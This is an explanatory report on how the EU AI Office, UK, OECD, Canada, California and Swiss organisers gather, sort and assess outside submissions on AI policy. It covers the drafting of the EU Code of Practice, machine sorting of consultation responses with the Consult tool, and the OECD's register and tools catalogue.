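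The centre's experience with voluntary guidance would be useful for this work but does not guarantee it a role. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, one of the government's main cybersecurity agencies, was missing from the project. CISA helped write the centre's guidance on AI incidents the same month.

Outsiders can try to reach the task force uninvited. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, publicly proposed priorities for it, including self-regulation and the security of open models. A well-known think tank can expect officials to notice such a proposal. A small research group would probably do better to persuade one of the six companies to raise the idea, since those companies signed the accord and will have to follow the standards.

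## How do the EU AI Office, the United Kingdom and other national institutes review outside proposals?

In 2024 the EU's AI Office asked open questions about how to regulate general-purpose AI models, and it then collected comments on three drafts of one document. The US centre used these two methods separately. The UK government usually publishes a single long reply to everyone who answered a consultation, and it has started using AI to sort the answers.

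### Three drafts of the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Office started with a public consultation, which ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and drew almost 430 submissions. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute* (2024) lists three uses for the submissions: the Code, the AI Office's work on enforcing the Act, and a template for summarising the data that developers train their models on. A photographers' association's comment on copyright could therefore influence the template even if it had no effect on the Code.

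The AI Office promised respondents a summary based on aggregated data, according to the copy of the form in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act*.

The office also invited people to help draw up the Code, and nearly 1,000 took part in the opening meeting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of serious risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, and they wrote the Code, whereas officials write the drafts at the OECD and the US centre.

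| Version | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Two weeks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Just under four weeks, including Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Just under three weeks |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The drafters, like the commenters, worked quickly. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and released the second draft three weeks after the deadline. The chairs wrote in their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had focused on clarifying the text and adding essential details because of the short timeframe. They may not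 have had time to consider proposals for a different structure.

### Ratings and text boxes

ACT, the trade association for app developers, published its answers to the survey on the first draft, so outsiders can see what the AI Office asked. In the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), respondents rated each measure by choosing one of four options:

- remove it entirely
- edit or clarify it substantially
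- edit or clarify it lightly
- keep it roughly as it is

Respondents could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator, with up to 2,000 characters for each answer. These ratings are more useful to a drafter than a scale from "agree" to "disagree", because people who disagree with a measure may want to strengthen, weaken or delete it. The text boxes let respondents specify which.

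ACT used them to argue that the first measure, which required developers to document their models for the AI Office, could burden small companies disproportionately. It suggested simpler templates and lighter requirements for smaller organisations. As an indicator, it proposed the percentage of documentation fields that regulators had filled in beforehand.

On the next measure, ACT put nearly the same paragraph in the boxes for improvements, an indicator and additional measures. Anyone counting suggestions box by box would have counted it three times. The paragraph also described what the documentation should contain, which is not an indicator. ACT left many later boxes empty, which the AI Office had said was allowed.

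The research group that wants developers to repeat safety tests on the final version of a model could not have fit its two pages into one of the form's text boxes, which held 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. The group could have attached the pages, but the AI Office warned people to also put the content of any attachment in the text boxes, to make sure the chairs engaged with it.

The group would also have had to join the drafting process first. The AI Office published the drafts, but it discarded survey responses from people who were not registered participants. Each organisation could submit only one response.

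The EU AI Office kept the responses confidential, unlike those in the US docket on agent security. Outsiders can compare a response with the final Code only if the participant published it, as ACT did.

The AI Office told participants that the final Code should reflect their submissions "as far as possible". This aim is more ambitious than NIST's promise to consider comments, but it leaves open what the drafters should do when submissions conflict, as those of publishers and AI companies often did on copyright.

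### Access to the drafters

Participants could send written comments to the chairs, but they did not have equal access to the other ways of reaching them. Companies that develop general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. The Commission said this was because the Code was mainly addressed to those companies.

Everyone else relied on the working group meetings. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, while others submitted questions online. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, adds that participants voted on one another's questions and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told the investigators that the office sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.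 Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

Voting on questions saves time in a meeting with hundreds of people, but it favours subjects that many participants already care about. A technical question about whether test results still hold after further training might get few votes even if the answer would change the Code.

Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. EPD, a group that promotes democracy, put civil society's share of participants at 11% and industry's at nearly half. Both could be accurate, because model developers make up only a small part of industry. The number of participants on each side doesn't show who had more influence, since the developers had their own meetings with the drafters.

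The Commission said it would share the minutes of those meetings with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and other companies only after the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said that by then the organisers were telling civil society to expect only minor changes.

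Large companies also made requests outside the official process. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, asking in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk instead of one that developers must always assess. The third draft made that change. The investigators treated this as a lobbying success, and the timing is consistent with that. But the drafters may have had other reasons, and outsiders cannot check how many other participants asked for the same change because the survey responses are confidential.

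Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that some campaigners accused the organisers of giving US technology companies privileged access. Others praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical demands kept people out. That second problem is hard to fix by inviting more people, because a charity with one person following the Code could attend every meeting and still not have time to comment on each measure within two weeks.

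A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that no procedural rules governed the drafting of the Code. People who comment on a proposed US rule have legal rights, but participants in the Code had to rely mostly on the AI Office's description of how it would run the process.

The biggest gap in the record is between the third draft, which contained 18 commitments, and the final Code, which has 12. MediaLaws reports that the drafters paused after criticism of the third draft and that further consultations with model developers followed. More than three months passed between the last comment deadline and publication, without another public draft. Participants could not comment on the last changes before the Code went to the Commission and member states for approval.

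The AI Office counted more than 1,600 feedback responses over the three drafts, according to its closing message to participants, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. The Commission has since used the same model for its code on labelling AI-generated content, which six independent experts drafted, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

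### A think tank reads the answers

The AI Office hired three consultancies to support the drafting process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before the 13 drafters used them. Wavestone would not say which tasks the three had carried out.

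If the sources are right, drafters may have seen only a summary of some submissions, which made the consultants' independence important. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS, and the other two consultants had business ties with AI developers. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaign groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

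CEPS's summaries for the Code are not public, but its analysis of another consultation is. In late 2024 the AI Office asked how it should explain the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its list of prohibited uses, such as social scoring. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers the answers to all 88 questions, in nine sections. The first 21 questions were only about the respondents themselves.

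Nearly 400 people and organisations replied. Industry organisations, AI providers and companies that use AI made up 47.2% of respondents, civil society groups 14.1%, academics 10.7% and ordinary citizens 5.7%. To its credit, given the criticism of its corporate members, CEPS warned that the results might not represent the people most affected by AI. Germany had the most respondents (72), followed by Belgium (58), whose high figure probably reflects the number of lobby groups in Brussels more than national interest in the definition of AI.

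CEPS could report exact counts for the multiple-choice answers. Respondents rated, from 1 to 10, how much each part of the legal definition of AI needed clarifying. The phrase "a machine-based system" got the lowest rating from 125 respondents, while 142 gave the highest rating to the part about how a system "infers" its outputs from its inputs. An official with limited time could use these counts to decide which part to explain first.

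Respondents explained in their written answers why inference mattered so much. Many feared that the definition would cover ordinary software, such as tax calculators or logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome. They wanted the AI Office to publish examples of systems that don't count as AI. Others worried that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to avoid the rules.

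CEPS grouped these answers by theme but described their frequency with words such as "many", "several" and "a significant number". Its report has no chapter on method and, unlike the OECD's analysis of comments on risk thresholds, gives no counts for the written answers, so readers cannot tell how many people "several" means.

The report also makes it hard to separate what respondents wanted from what CEPS thought. After summarising the comments on the definition, it recommends that the AI Office consider a "complexity threshold", so that only sufficiently complex models count as AI, but it does not attribute the idea to any respondent. The suggestion could be a common request, one company's proposal or the analysts' own.

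Some of CEPS's interpretation is also questionable. When asked whether they knew of an AI system that met the Act's definition of harmful manipulation, 38.9% of respondents gave no answer. CEPS suggested that this might reflect the complexity of the subject, but some respondents may have skipped the question because the form had 88 of them. In one sentence, CEPS also put the combined share of industry organisations and AI providers at "over 26%", although its own figures add up to 36%.

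The Commission published its guidelines on the AI Act's bans and its definition of AI in February 2025 and the CEPS report in May, as MLex's *Stakeholder inputs on AI Act’s bans, AI definition released by EU Commission* (2025) noted. Officials may have seen the analysis earlier. They drew on the consultations when they wrote the guidelines, according to IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. But CEPS analysed only the answers and did not check how they affected the guidelines. A respondent who had asked the Commission to exclude logistic regression would have to search the guidelines to find out whether it had.

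People can request more documents about this consultation under the EU's access rules. The researcher Arto Lanamäki did so successfully, as Lanamäki's *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines* shows. Most organisations (85%) agreed to let the AI Office publish at least their name and details.

### The UK's published response

British departments usually answer a consultation with a document that summarises the responses and gives the government's position. The previous Conservative government did this with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). In March 2023 it had proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI and opened a 12-week consultation on them. It published its response in February 2024, more than seven months after the consultation closed, although official guidance sets a target of 12 weeks.

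The UK government's format has advantages over both CEPS's report and the US centre's summary of comments on agents. The government sorted the evidence under ten topics, such as regulators' capabilities and legal responsibility for AI, and gave its reply alongside. Annexes described the method, listed the respondents and set out the individual questions. The research group could have looked up its name and read what the government thought of the comments on foundation models, but it might not have found its own argument about testing.

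The government also explained why it would not legislate yet. It accepted that AI would eventually require binding rules in every country, and it made a case for placing some on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. But it argued that acting before it understood the risks could hold back useful technology and leave the government unable to adapt. Anyone who had asked for a law could dispute this reasoning, while respondents to NIST's questions about agents had no comparable statement to answer.

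The response is less reliable as evidence of what the consultation changed. In the foreword, the minister wrote that the government had set up a central function to coordinate regulators, "building on feedback from the consultation". The government had already proposed that function in the consultation document, so the feedback may have improved the plan or encouraged ministers to go ahead, but it was not the source of the idea. The government also used the response to report what it had learned from the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which most respondents did not take part in.

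The minister expected technical experts at the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to help develop the government's approach to the most capable models. Because those experts test models themselves, they might be a better audience for a narrow proposal about testing than the officials who wrote the response.

### Sorting responses by machine

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for departments, developed a tool named Consult to help officials read them. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe four steps:

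1. Consult finds common themes in all the answers to a question and produces a list.
2. Officials who know the subject revise the list by merging, splitting, renaming or adding themes.
3. A large language model matches each response to one or more themes.
4. Officials check the matches and correct them.

The team first tested Consult on a live consultation in Scotland about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves. They read each response alongside the themes Consult had chosen for it and changed any themes they thought were wrong.

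The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. To give partial credit for the rest, the team calculated an F1 score, which counts correct themes and penalises both missing and unnecessary ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{unnecessary} + \text{missing}}$$

Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer adds C. Two themes are correct, none is unnecessary and one is missing, so the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.76.

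In an earlier test, two human reviewers chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses, and their F1 score was 0.81. By this measure, Consult agreed with a human reviewer nearly as closely as another human would have.

The comparison probably makes the tool look slightly better than it is. The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and they took a median of 23 seconds per response. A busy person may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen unprompted. In a stricter test, reviewers would label the responses before seeing Consult's labels.

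### What Consult missed

Makinson and colleagues argue that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. By that measure, the errors were mostly small. When reviewers corrected the labels, themes moved by about one place in the ranking on average, although one theme moved five places on the first question and another did so on the third.

On the second question, Consult found theme A most often (318 times), followed by theme B (277). After the corrections, B led with 329 and A had 250. The evaluation counts this as a success because the top three themes stayed the same, but an official who reported the uncorrected result would have named the wrong theme as the most common.

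A more serious weakness was Consult's handling of unusual responses. Reviewers used the label "Other", for reasons that were not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it only 47 times. Consult used "No Reason Given" more often than reviewers did, 1,086 times compared with 723. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had apparently recorded some unexpected arguments as no argument at all.

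Not all of these were new ideas, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" for responses that were simply negative or that fit a theme they had overlooked. They later noted that Consult's first list had included most of the missing themes, before the tool shortened it for their review. The team concluded that keeping more of the original list could help.

Still, this kind of error would be serious in AI policy, where one respondent may have noticed a problem that nobody else has. If the research group were the only one to argue that test results might not apply to the final version of a model, its response could be filed under "testing", "Other" or, at worst, "No Reason Given". A human analyst can make the same mistake.

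The test also used short texts, and even the responses that took reviewers more than a minute averaged only 138 words. The Department for Transport's separate tool had analysed 200,000 responses totalling a little over 8 million words, or about 40 words each, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*. Submissions on AI governance often run to many pages of connected argument. Good results on short answers are encouraging, but they don't establish that a tool can follow a long technical case.

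The amount of human checking is likely to matter more as the number of responses grows. Public Sector Executive reported that, in a later exercise for a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours verifying the results. At the Scottish reviewers' median speed, one person could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total, so most responses probably were not checked individually unless several people each worked that long. The tool's results matched those of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time.

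The UK government has said that officials will always review the themes and how the Consult tool sorts responses into them. They can do this by filtering and searching on a dashboard, without necessarily reading every response. The Scottish reviewers wanted to move towards checking only a share of them, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first.

Consult does not make policy decisions or judge whether an argument is sound, according to *Consult*, an official record from the science and technology department (DSIT).

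### Canada and California

Canada's government has used AI to read comments on AI policy. In October 2025, its industry department held a 30-day "sprint" that drew 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The department used four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify common themes in the responses. It published its summary around the start of February 2026.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) criticised what the Canadian government left out of its account of the results. Analysts who sort comments by theme risk giving a false impression of agreement. Someone who wants strict licensing of AI developers and someone who wants no new rules might both appear under "regulation", and a summary could then report that regulation was a major concern for Canadians.

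The choice of models also raises a question of independence, similar to the one about CEPS. All four companies have a commercial interest in Canada's AI policy, though that does not mean their models distorted the comments. Using several models made it possible to compare their results, but the comparison would not reveal a weakness they might all share, such as the difficulty Consult had with unusual arguments. A sample that people had labelled independently would be a better check.

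California's process was much smaller. A working group that advised the state on frontier AI (the most advanced models) published a draft report with a feedback form in March 2025. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The group summarised the comments in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) without naming anyone, in keeping with the form's privacy terms.

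In the final report, published that June, the group also explains how it incorporated the feedback. A few people can read all 60 submissions and discuss individual points, which would be much harder with 64,600. Some respondents published their own comments, so readers can compare them with the draft, the final text and the group's account of what it changed.

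## What criteria are applied to a proposed framework?

A framework is a structured method for managing AI risks, such as a set of tests to run before releasing a model and rules for acting on the results. Companies and researchers write many frameworks and would like public bodies to recognise them. Those bodies mostly check whether the sender has followed the instructions. The clearest case of a formal judgement on content is the EU's assessment of a document it had commissioned itself.

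### Getting into the Hiroshima register

Organisations use the OECD's Hiroshima register to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and its entry checks are basic. Under the rules for the current pilot of version 2.0, the OECD secretariat checks only for an eligible jurisdiction, complete answers and working links, and does not assess the substance of the answers. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) reports that the secretariat did not do so when the register opened either.

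The OECD states on the page where it now publishes reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication. Taken literally, this means it does not even check that every question has an answer, although an online form can do that automatically. It is therefore uncertain whether staff still make all three checks from the pilot, but they clearly do not check the substance.

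The pilot rules also allow the OECD to remove an organisation from the list for any of four reasons:

- It turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed a report for more than a year.
- It misses the deadline for a follow-up report that the OECD requested.
- It has acted inconsistently with its report, or knowingly given inaccurate information.

Staff could establish the first three from their own records. To establish the fourth, someone would have to compare the report with what the company does. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but it does not have to.

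The OECD does not seem to enforce the one-year limit strictly. On 19 November 2026, its table still included AI21, whose only report was from March 2025, and SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had last reported in April 2025. The rules allow but do not require the OECD to remove organisations, and it may be keeping old reports as an archive.

The table shows 35 reports under version 2.0, in addition to the 25 from the first round. They come from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, which has reported in both rounds. A school can therefore meet the same entry criteria as a company that trains frontier models.

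The OECD studies the reports after publishing them. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) covered the 20 organisations that had reported by then. The other five reports in the first round arrived between October and December. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, version 2.0 combines tick boxes with written answers on several questions, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice.

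The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post from 1 December 2026, covers 31 organisations, 26 of which build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight said they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. One of the eight appears to be a very small firm that checks what each of its AI tools could do without human action.

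These figures can show a company what its peers are doing, but not whether the small firm's checks work better than a large company's, or whether either company carries out its checks as described.

### A catalogue both vetted and "not vetted"

The OECD's other collection, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, would be more useful to someone promoting a framework. It accepts almost anything that might make AI more trustworthy, including software, guidelines and staff workshops. Anyone can submit a tool, whether or not they created it.

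The OECD says its secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". It encourages organisations to update their entries during a biannual review, with help from business, trade union and civil society groups, and removes any initiative that nobody has updated for two years. But in a disclaimer on the same page, it says the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

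Both statements could be true if staff vet the entry and not the tool. For example, an entry for bias-detection software could correctly state who made it and what it is for, even if the software misses most biased decisions.

The form for describing experiences with a tool supports this interpretation. The OECD tells contributors to keep a neutral tone, avoid promotional language and make only objective statements, and says the secretariat will review submissions. "Objectivity" here seems to mean that an entry should not read like an advertisement. A reader who saw the promise to vet for accuracy but missed the disclaimer would probably expect more than that.

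Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, acknowledged that the organisation could not vet every tool, according to *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was responding to *Risky Analysis*, a study by Kaye and Dixon (2023) for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Dixon had helped create the catalogue.

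The researchers found 15 catalogue entries that used or mentioned at least one of three methods they considered problematic:

- **The four-fifths rule** is a US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below four-fifths, so the employer should investigate.
- **SHAP and LIME** are two techniques for estimating how much each piece of input contributed to a model's output, such as how far an applicant's income affected a decision to refuse a loan.

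Perset agreed with the researchers' concerns. As well as checking the entries for accuracy, a reviewer would need to know when SHAP gives misleading results and whether the tool's users are likely to encounter those cases. Checking accuracy alone would not have solved the problem, because an entry can truthfully state that a tool uses SHAP.

The OECD adds some tools to the catalogue without anyone submitting them. It automatically collects AI projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, if enough users have bookmarked or copied them. It gives the cut-off as the 90th percentile in one place and the 99th in another. ChatGPT fills in some of the fields, and the OECD says someone later reviews the data. Popularity is a reasonable way to find tools that people use, but a popular tool can still rely on a flawed method.

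The catalogue's definition of a relevant tool is also broad. In June 2026 the OECD added FlowMS, which uses AI to find unusual water consumption in Amazon's buildings but is not obviously a method for making AI trustworthy.

Companies can nevertheless present a listing as a mark of quality. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and introduced the list as "approved tools". A customer could easily conclude that the OECD had tested them.

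### The 2021 scheme for comparing tools

The catalogue takes most of its categories from the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which set out a common way to describe tools. An expert working group developed the scheme over ten online meetings, using examples it had collected in a June 2020 survey. The group's co-chairs were a US government delegate and employees of Microsoft and IBM. Large companies, including those two, had supplied many of the technical tools in the survey.

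The scheme sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational types. It also records who made a tool, OECD categories for the maker's country and stakeholder group, the problem the tool addresses and the resources needed to use it. Two tools from the survey illustrate how this works:

| Field | AI Fairness 360 | Good Work by Design |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | IBM | German Trade Union Confederation |
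| Stakeholder group | Private sector | Trade union |
| Type | Technical | Procedural |
| Objective | Fairness | Inclusive implementation |
| Description | Open-source software with about 70 measures of bias and 10 methods for reducing it | Guidelines for introducing AI at work in a way that employees accept |

An employer could use these entries to decide which tool to look at first. The software would suit engineers who need to test a hiring model, and the guidelines would suit managers planning how to introduce it. The employer could not learn from the entries whether the software had made any hiring model fairer or whether the guidelines had benefited employees.

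The OECD wrote in 2021 that its scheme was "not designed to assess the quality or completeness of an individual tool". It was less careful in a blog post, *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, which described a framework "to evaluate different approaches" that would help people determine how well a tool supported the OECD's principles. The scheme's fields fit the first description better, because they help people find and compare tools but leave them to judge the tools' quality.

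### The EU's adequacy assessment

The EU went further with its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Article 56 of the AI Act, as MediaLaws quotes it, required the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents member states, to assess the Code and publish their conclusions.

Assessors of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI had to decide whether it covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to all developers of general-purpose models and includes duties on transparency and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which could cause "systemic", or large-scale, harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code's transparency and copyright chapters address Article 53, and its safety and security chapter addresses Article 55.

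On 1 August 2025, three weeks after the final Code came out, the Commission published an opinion that the Code met the requirements of both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* adds that the Board was to issue a separate assessment and that the Code would remain subject to monitoring and possible changes. The Commission now says that it and the Board have both confirmed the Code as adequate.

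This was a judgement about content. A completed form and working links would not have made up for a safety chapter that omitted one of the duties in Article 55. But a code can be adequate without being the best way to reduce risk. For example, if the Act did not require the repeat tests that the research group wants, the Code could omit them and still be adequate.

The Commission was also not independent of the Code it assessed, because its AI Office had organised the drafting, chosen the experts who wrote the Code and set the timetable. The Board's separate assessment was therefore a useful check, although the governments represented on the Board also had an interest in seeing the Code finished.

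Developers benefit from signing an adequate code. The European Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should make compliance more predictable and reduce paperwork. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules in some other way.

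That exception could give the AI Office a reason to examine an outside framework. A developer that had not signed the relevant part of the Code could adopt the framework and offer it as evidence of compliance. The AI Office would then be deciding whether that developer had met its legal duties, and would not have to decide whether other developers should use the framework.

### Criteria that appear only in practice

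Bodies also select ideas when they write a draft or condense many submissions. Their choices suggest four criteria that they rarely state: fit with the body's mandate, recurrence across submissions, evidence, and compatibility with existing documents.

A body may reject a proposal as outside its mandate before considering its quality. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the AI Act's provisions "principally guided" its drafters in deciding what belonged in the Code. Even an excellent proposal for AI in schools would have failed, because the Code is about developers of general-purpose models. Similarly, NIST excluded chatbots from its questions about agents, and the UN excluded military AI from the Global Dialogue.

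Recurrence matters most when someone has to reduce dozens of submissions to a short list. Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and GenAI Zürich, which runs an AI conference, and the ICT4Peace Foundation offered to collect ideas for it. Their call for input, *Shape Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy*, closed on Friday 10 April 2026. They delivered their synthesis to a Swiss government meeting the following Monday. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* confirms the meeting date.

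GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) condenses 55 submissions, 52 of them substantive, and a roundtable of 42 people into 15 recommendations. The organisers looked for recurring themes and points of agreement, and noted that the result was not a statistically representative survey. For each topic, they listed ideas from the roundtable and the submissions separately, then wrote a "consolidated view". This makes it possible to follow an idea through the document:

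| Idea in the submissions | Support, in the organisers' words | In a consolidated view? | In the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance toolkits for small firms, public bodies and regulators | "many respondents" | Yes | Yes |
| Certified computing power for private or regulated work | "some respondents" | Yes | Yes |
| A large Swiss health AI project | "a concrete proposal" | Yes | Yes, as a possible example |
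| Fast-track visas and payment for participants from poorer countries | "some respondents" | No | No |
| Active engagement with China | "one submission" | No | No |
| Hardware checks that let outsiders verify an AI agent | "one submission" | No | No |

The two ideas that came from a single submission disappeared after the first list. Neither was obviously bad, and hardware checks might be more useful than another toolkit, but the organisers were looking for agreement and did not assess whether the ideas would work.

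Recurrence was not a strict rule, however. The organisers kept the health project, though it may have come from only one or two people. It probably helped that the project would use the certified computing power that other respondents wanted, so the organisers could present it as an example of a wider theme. They left the visa proposal out of the recommendations, even though "some respondents" supported it and it would have been a practical way to increase participation from poorer countries, a goal the organisers strongly endorsed.

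The organisers gave extra weight to ideas that came up both at the roundtable and in the submissions. But at least eight people, including employees of AWS and NVIDIA, are listed as participants in both, so some of the agreement between the two sources may come from the same people repeating their views.

The sixth recommendation also names ICT4Peace's own toolkit as an example of what Switzerland could offer. The toolkit does not appear by name in the lists of participants' proposals. Someone may have mentioned it at the roundtable, but readers cannot tell whether it had more support than the toolkits the organisers left unnamed.

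In August the Swiss government announced the summit's two priorities in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Nearly all 15 recommendations would fit under one or the other, so readers can infer little from the priorities about which submissions mattered.

The third criterion is evidence, as the bodies' requests show. NIST wanted case studies and research that was not widely available. The OECD asks people who submit an experience with a tool to describe a specific goal and context, and to compare the tool with any others they tried. It also recommends including charts, code and links. A hospital that had tried two bias-detection tools on the same data could give other hospitals a useful comparison this way. But the OECD does not say that its staff will repeat the comparison, so the evidence mainly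 helps readers who can judge it themselves.

Compatibility is easier to measure. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. It found that 80% of the questions referred to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those (about 46% of all the questions) had "strong or partial alignment", according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. A company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse some of it, so the voluntary report takes less work.

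The OECD presents the Hiroshima framework's alignment with other risk frameworks and with the OECD's own guidance for companies as a feature. Submitters have noticed that such alignment appeals to public bodies. For example, one toolkit in the catalogue is advertised as linking test results to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the AI Act.

A drawback of compatibility as a criterion is that it favors a framework that repeats existing guidance in new words over one that deals with a neglected risk. The research group's rule about repeating tests is useful mainly if existing documents don't already contain it.

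### One framework on three routes

Suppose the research group expands its two pages into a ten-page risk framework. The framework divides AI models into three risk levels, lists safety tests for each, and requires developers to repeat the tests on the version they release. The last two pages report measurements from five models whose results changed during further training.

The group could submit the framework to the OECD's catalogue as a procedural tool, the category that includes risk management. Staff might object if the group called it "the most rigorous framework available", but they would be unlikely to repeat the measurements on the five models. If they accepted it, it would join entries such as one from August 2026, which the OECD describes as a "three-layer, enterprise-wide AI risk management and governance framework". Visitors would see short descriptions and labels, and would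 have to read both frameworks to find out which had better evidence.

The group would also need to update its entry at least every two years, or the OECD would remove it, even if the measurements were still correct. A weaker framework could stay as long as its author kept updating it.

The group could not upload its ten pages to the Hiroshima register as they stand. The first version of the register's form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers an organisation's own practices, such as how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. The group has no model to release, so it would need a developer to adopt the framework and describe it in an answer.

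The OECD says the pilot version of the form took three to four hours to complete. Version 2.0 lets organisations refer to tools in the catalogue and contribute new ones (OECD, 2026). The developer could therefore cite the group's catalogue entry, where readers of the report could find the framework. The OECD might later count the developer among the organisations that test models before release, but it would not check whether the developer had repeated the tests.

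If a public body held a consultation on how governments should manage risks from advanced AI, the group could submit its full framework. An analyst would probably sort its parts under separate themes. The analyst could include the risk levels in the summary as a common view if other respondents also suggested them, but might leave out the rule about final versions and the measurements behind it.

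The results would look different to an outsider, but none would amount to a judgement that the framework works:

| Route | What staff are likely to check | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| OECD catalogue | Whether the entry is accurate and neutrally worded | The framework exists, and someone has updated its entry within two years |
| Hiroshima register | At most, eligibility, complete answers and working links | A developer says it uses the framework |
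| Consultation | Whether the submission is relevant and which themes it fits | The group raised an idea, and perhaps how many others agreed |

### Does anybody score frameworks on merit?

The OECD, the UN, the US centre and the EU's AI Office appear to have no routine procedure for scoring outside frameworks on merit. Funding bodies do score applications against published criteria, but they do so to decide which research to fund. The EU's adequacy assessment judged one official code against two articles of law.

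Scoring frameworks would be difficult. To compare the research group's framework with the three-layer one in the catalogue, the OECD would have to find developers willing to try each and agree on what counts as success. The number of accidents would be a convincing measure, but serious accidents may be too rare to compare. Faults found before release would be easier to count, but a framework could score well even if most of them were trivial. The UN's Scientific Panel has found only limited evidence on the effects of AI governance measures in general, so the OECD would have little research to draw on.

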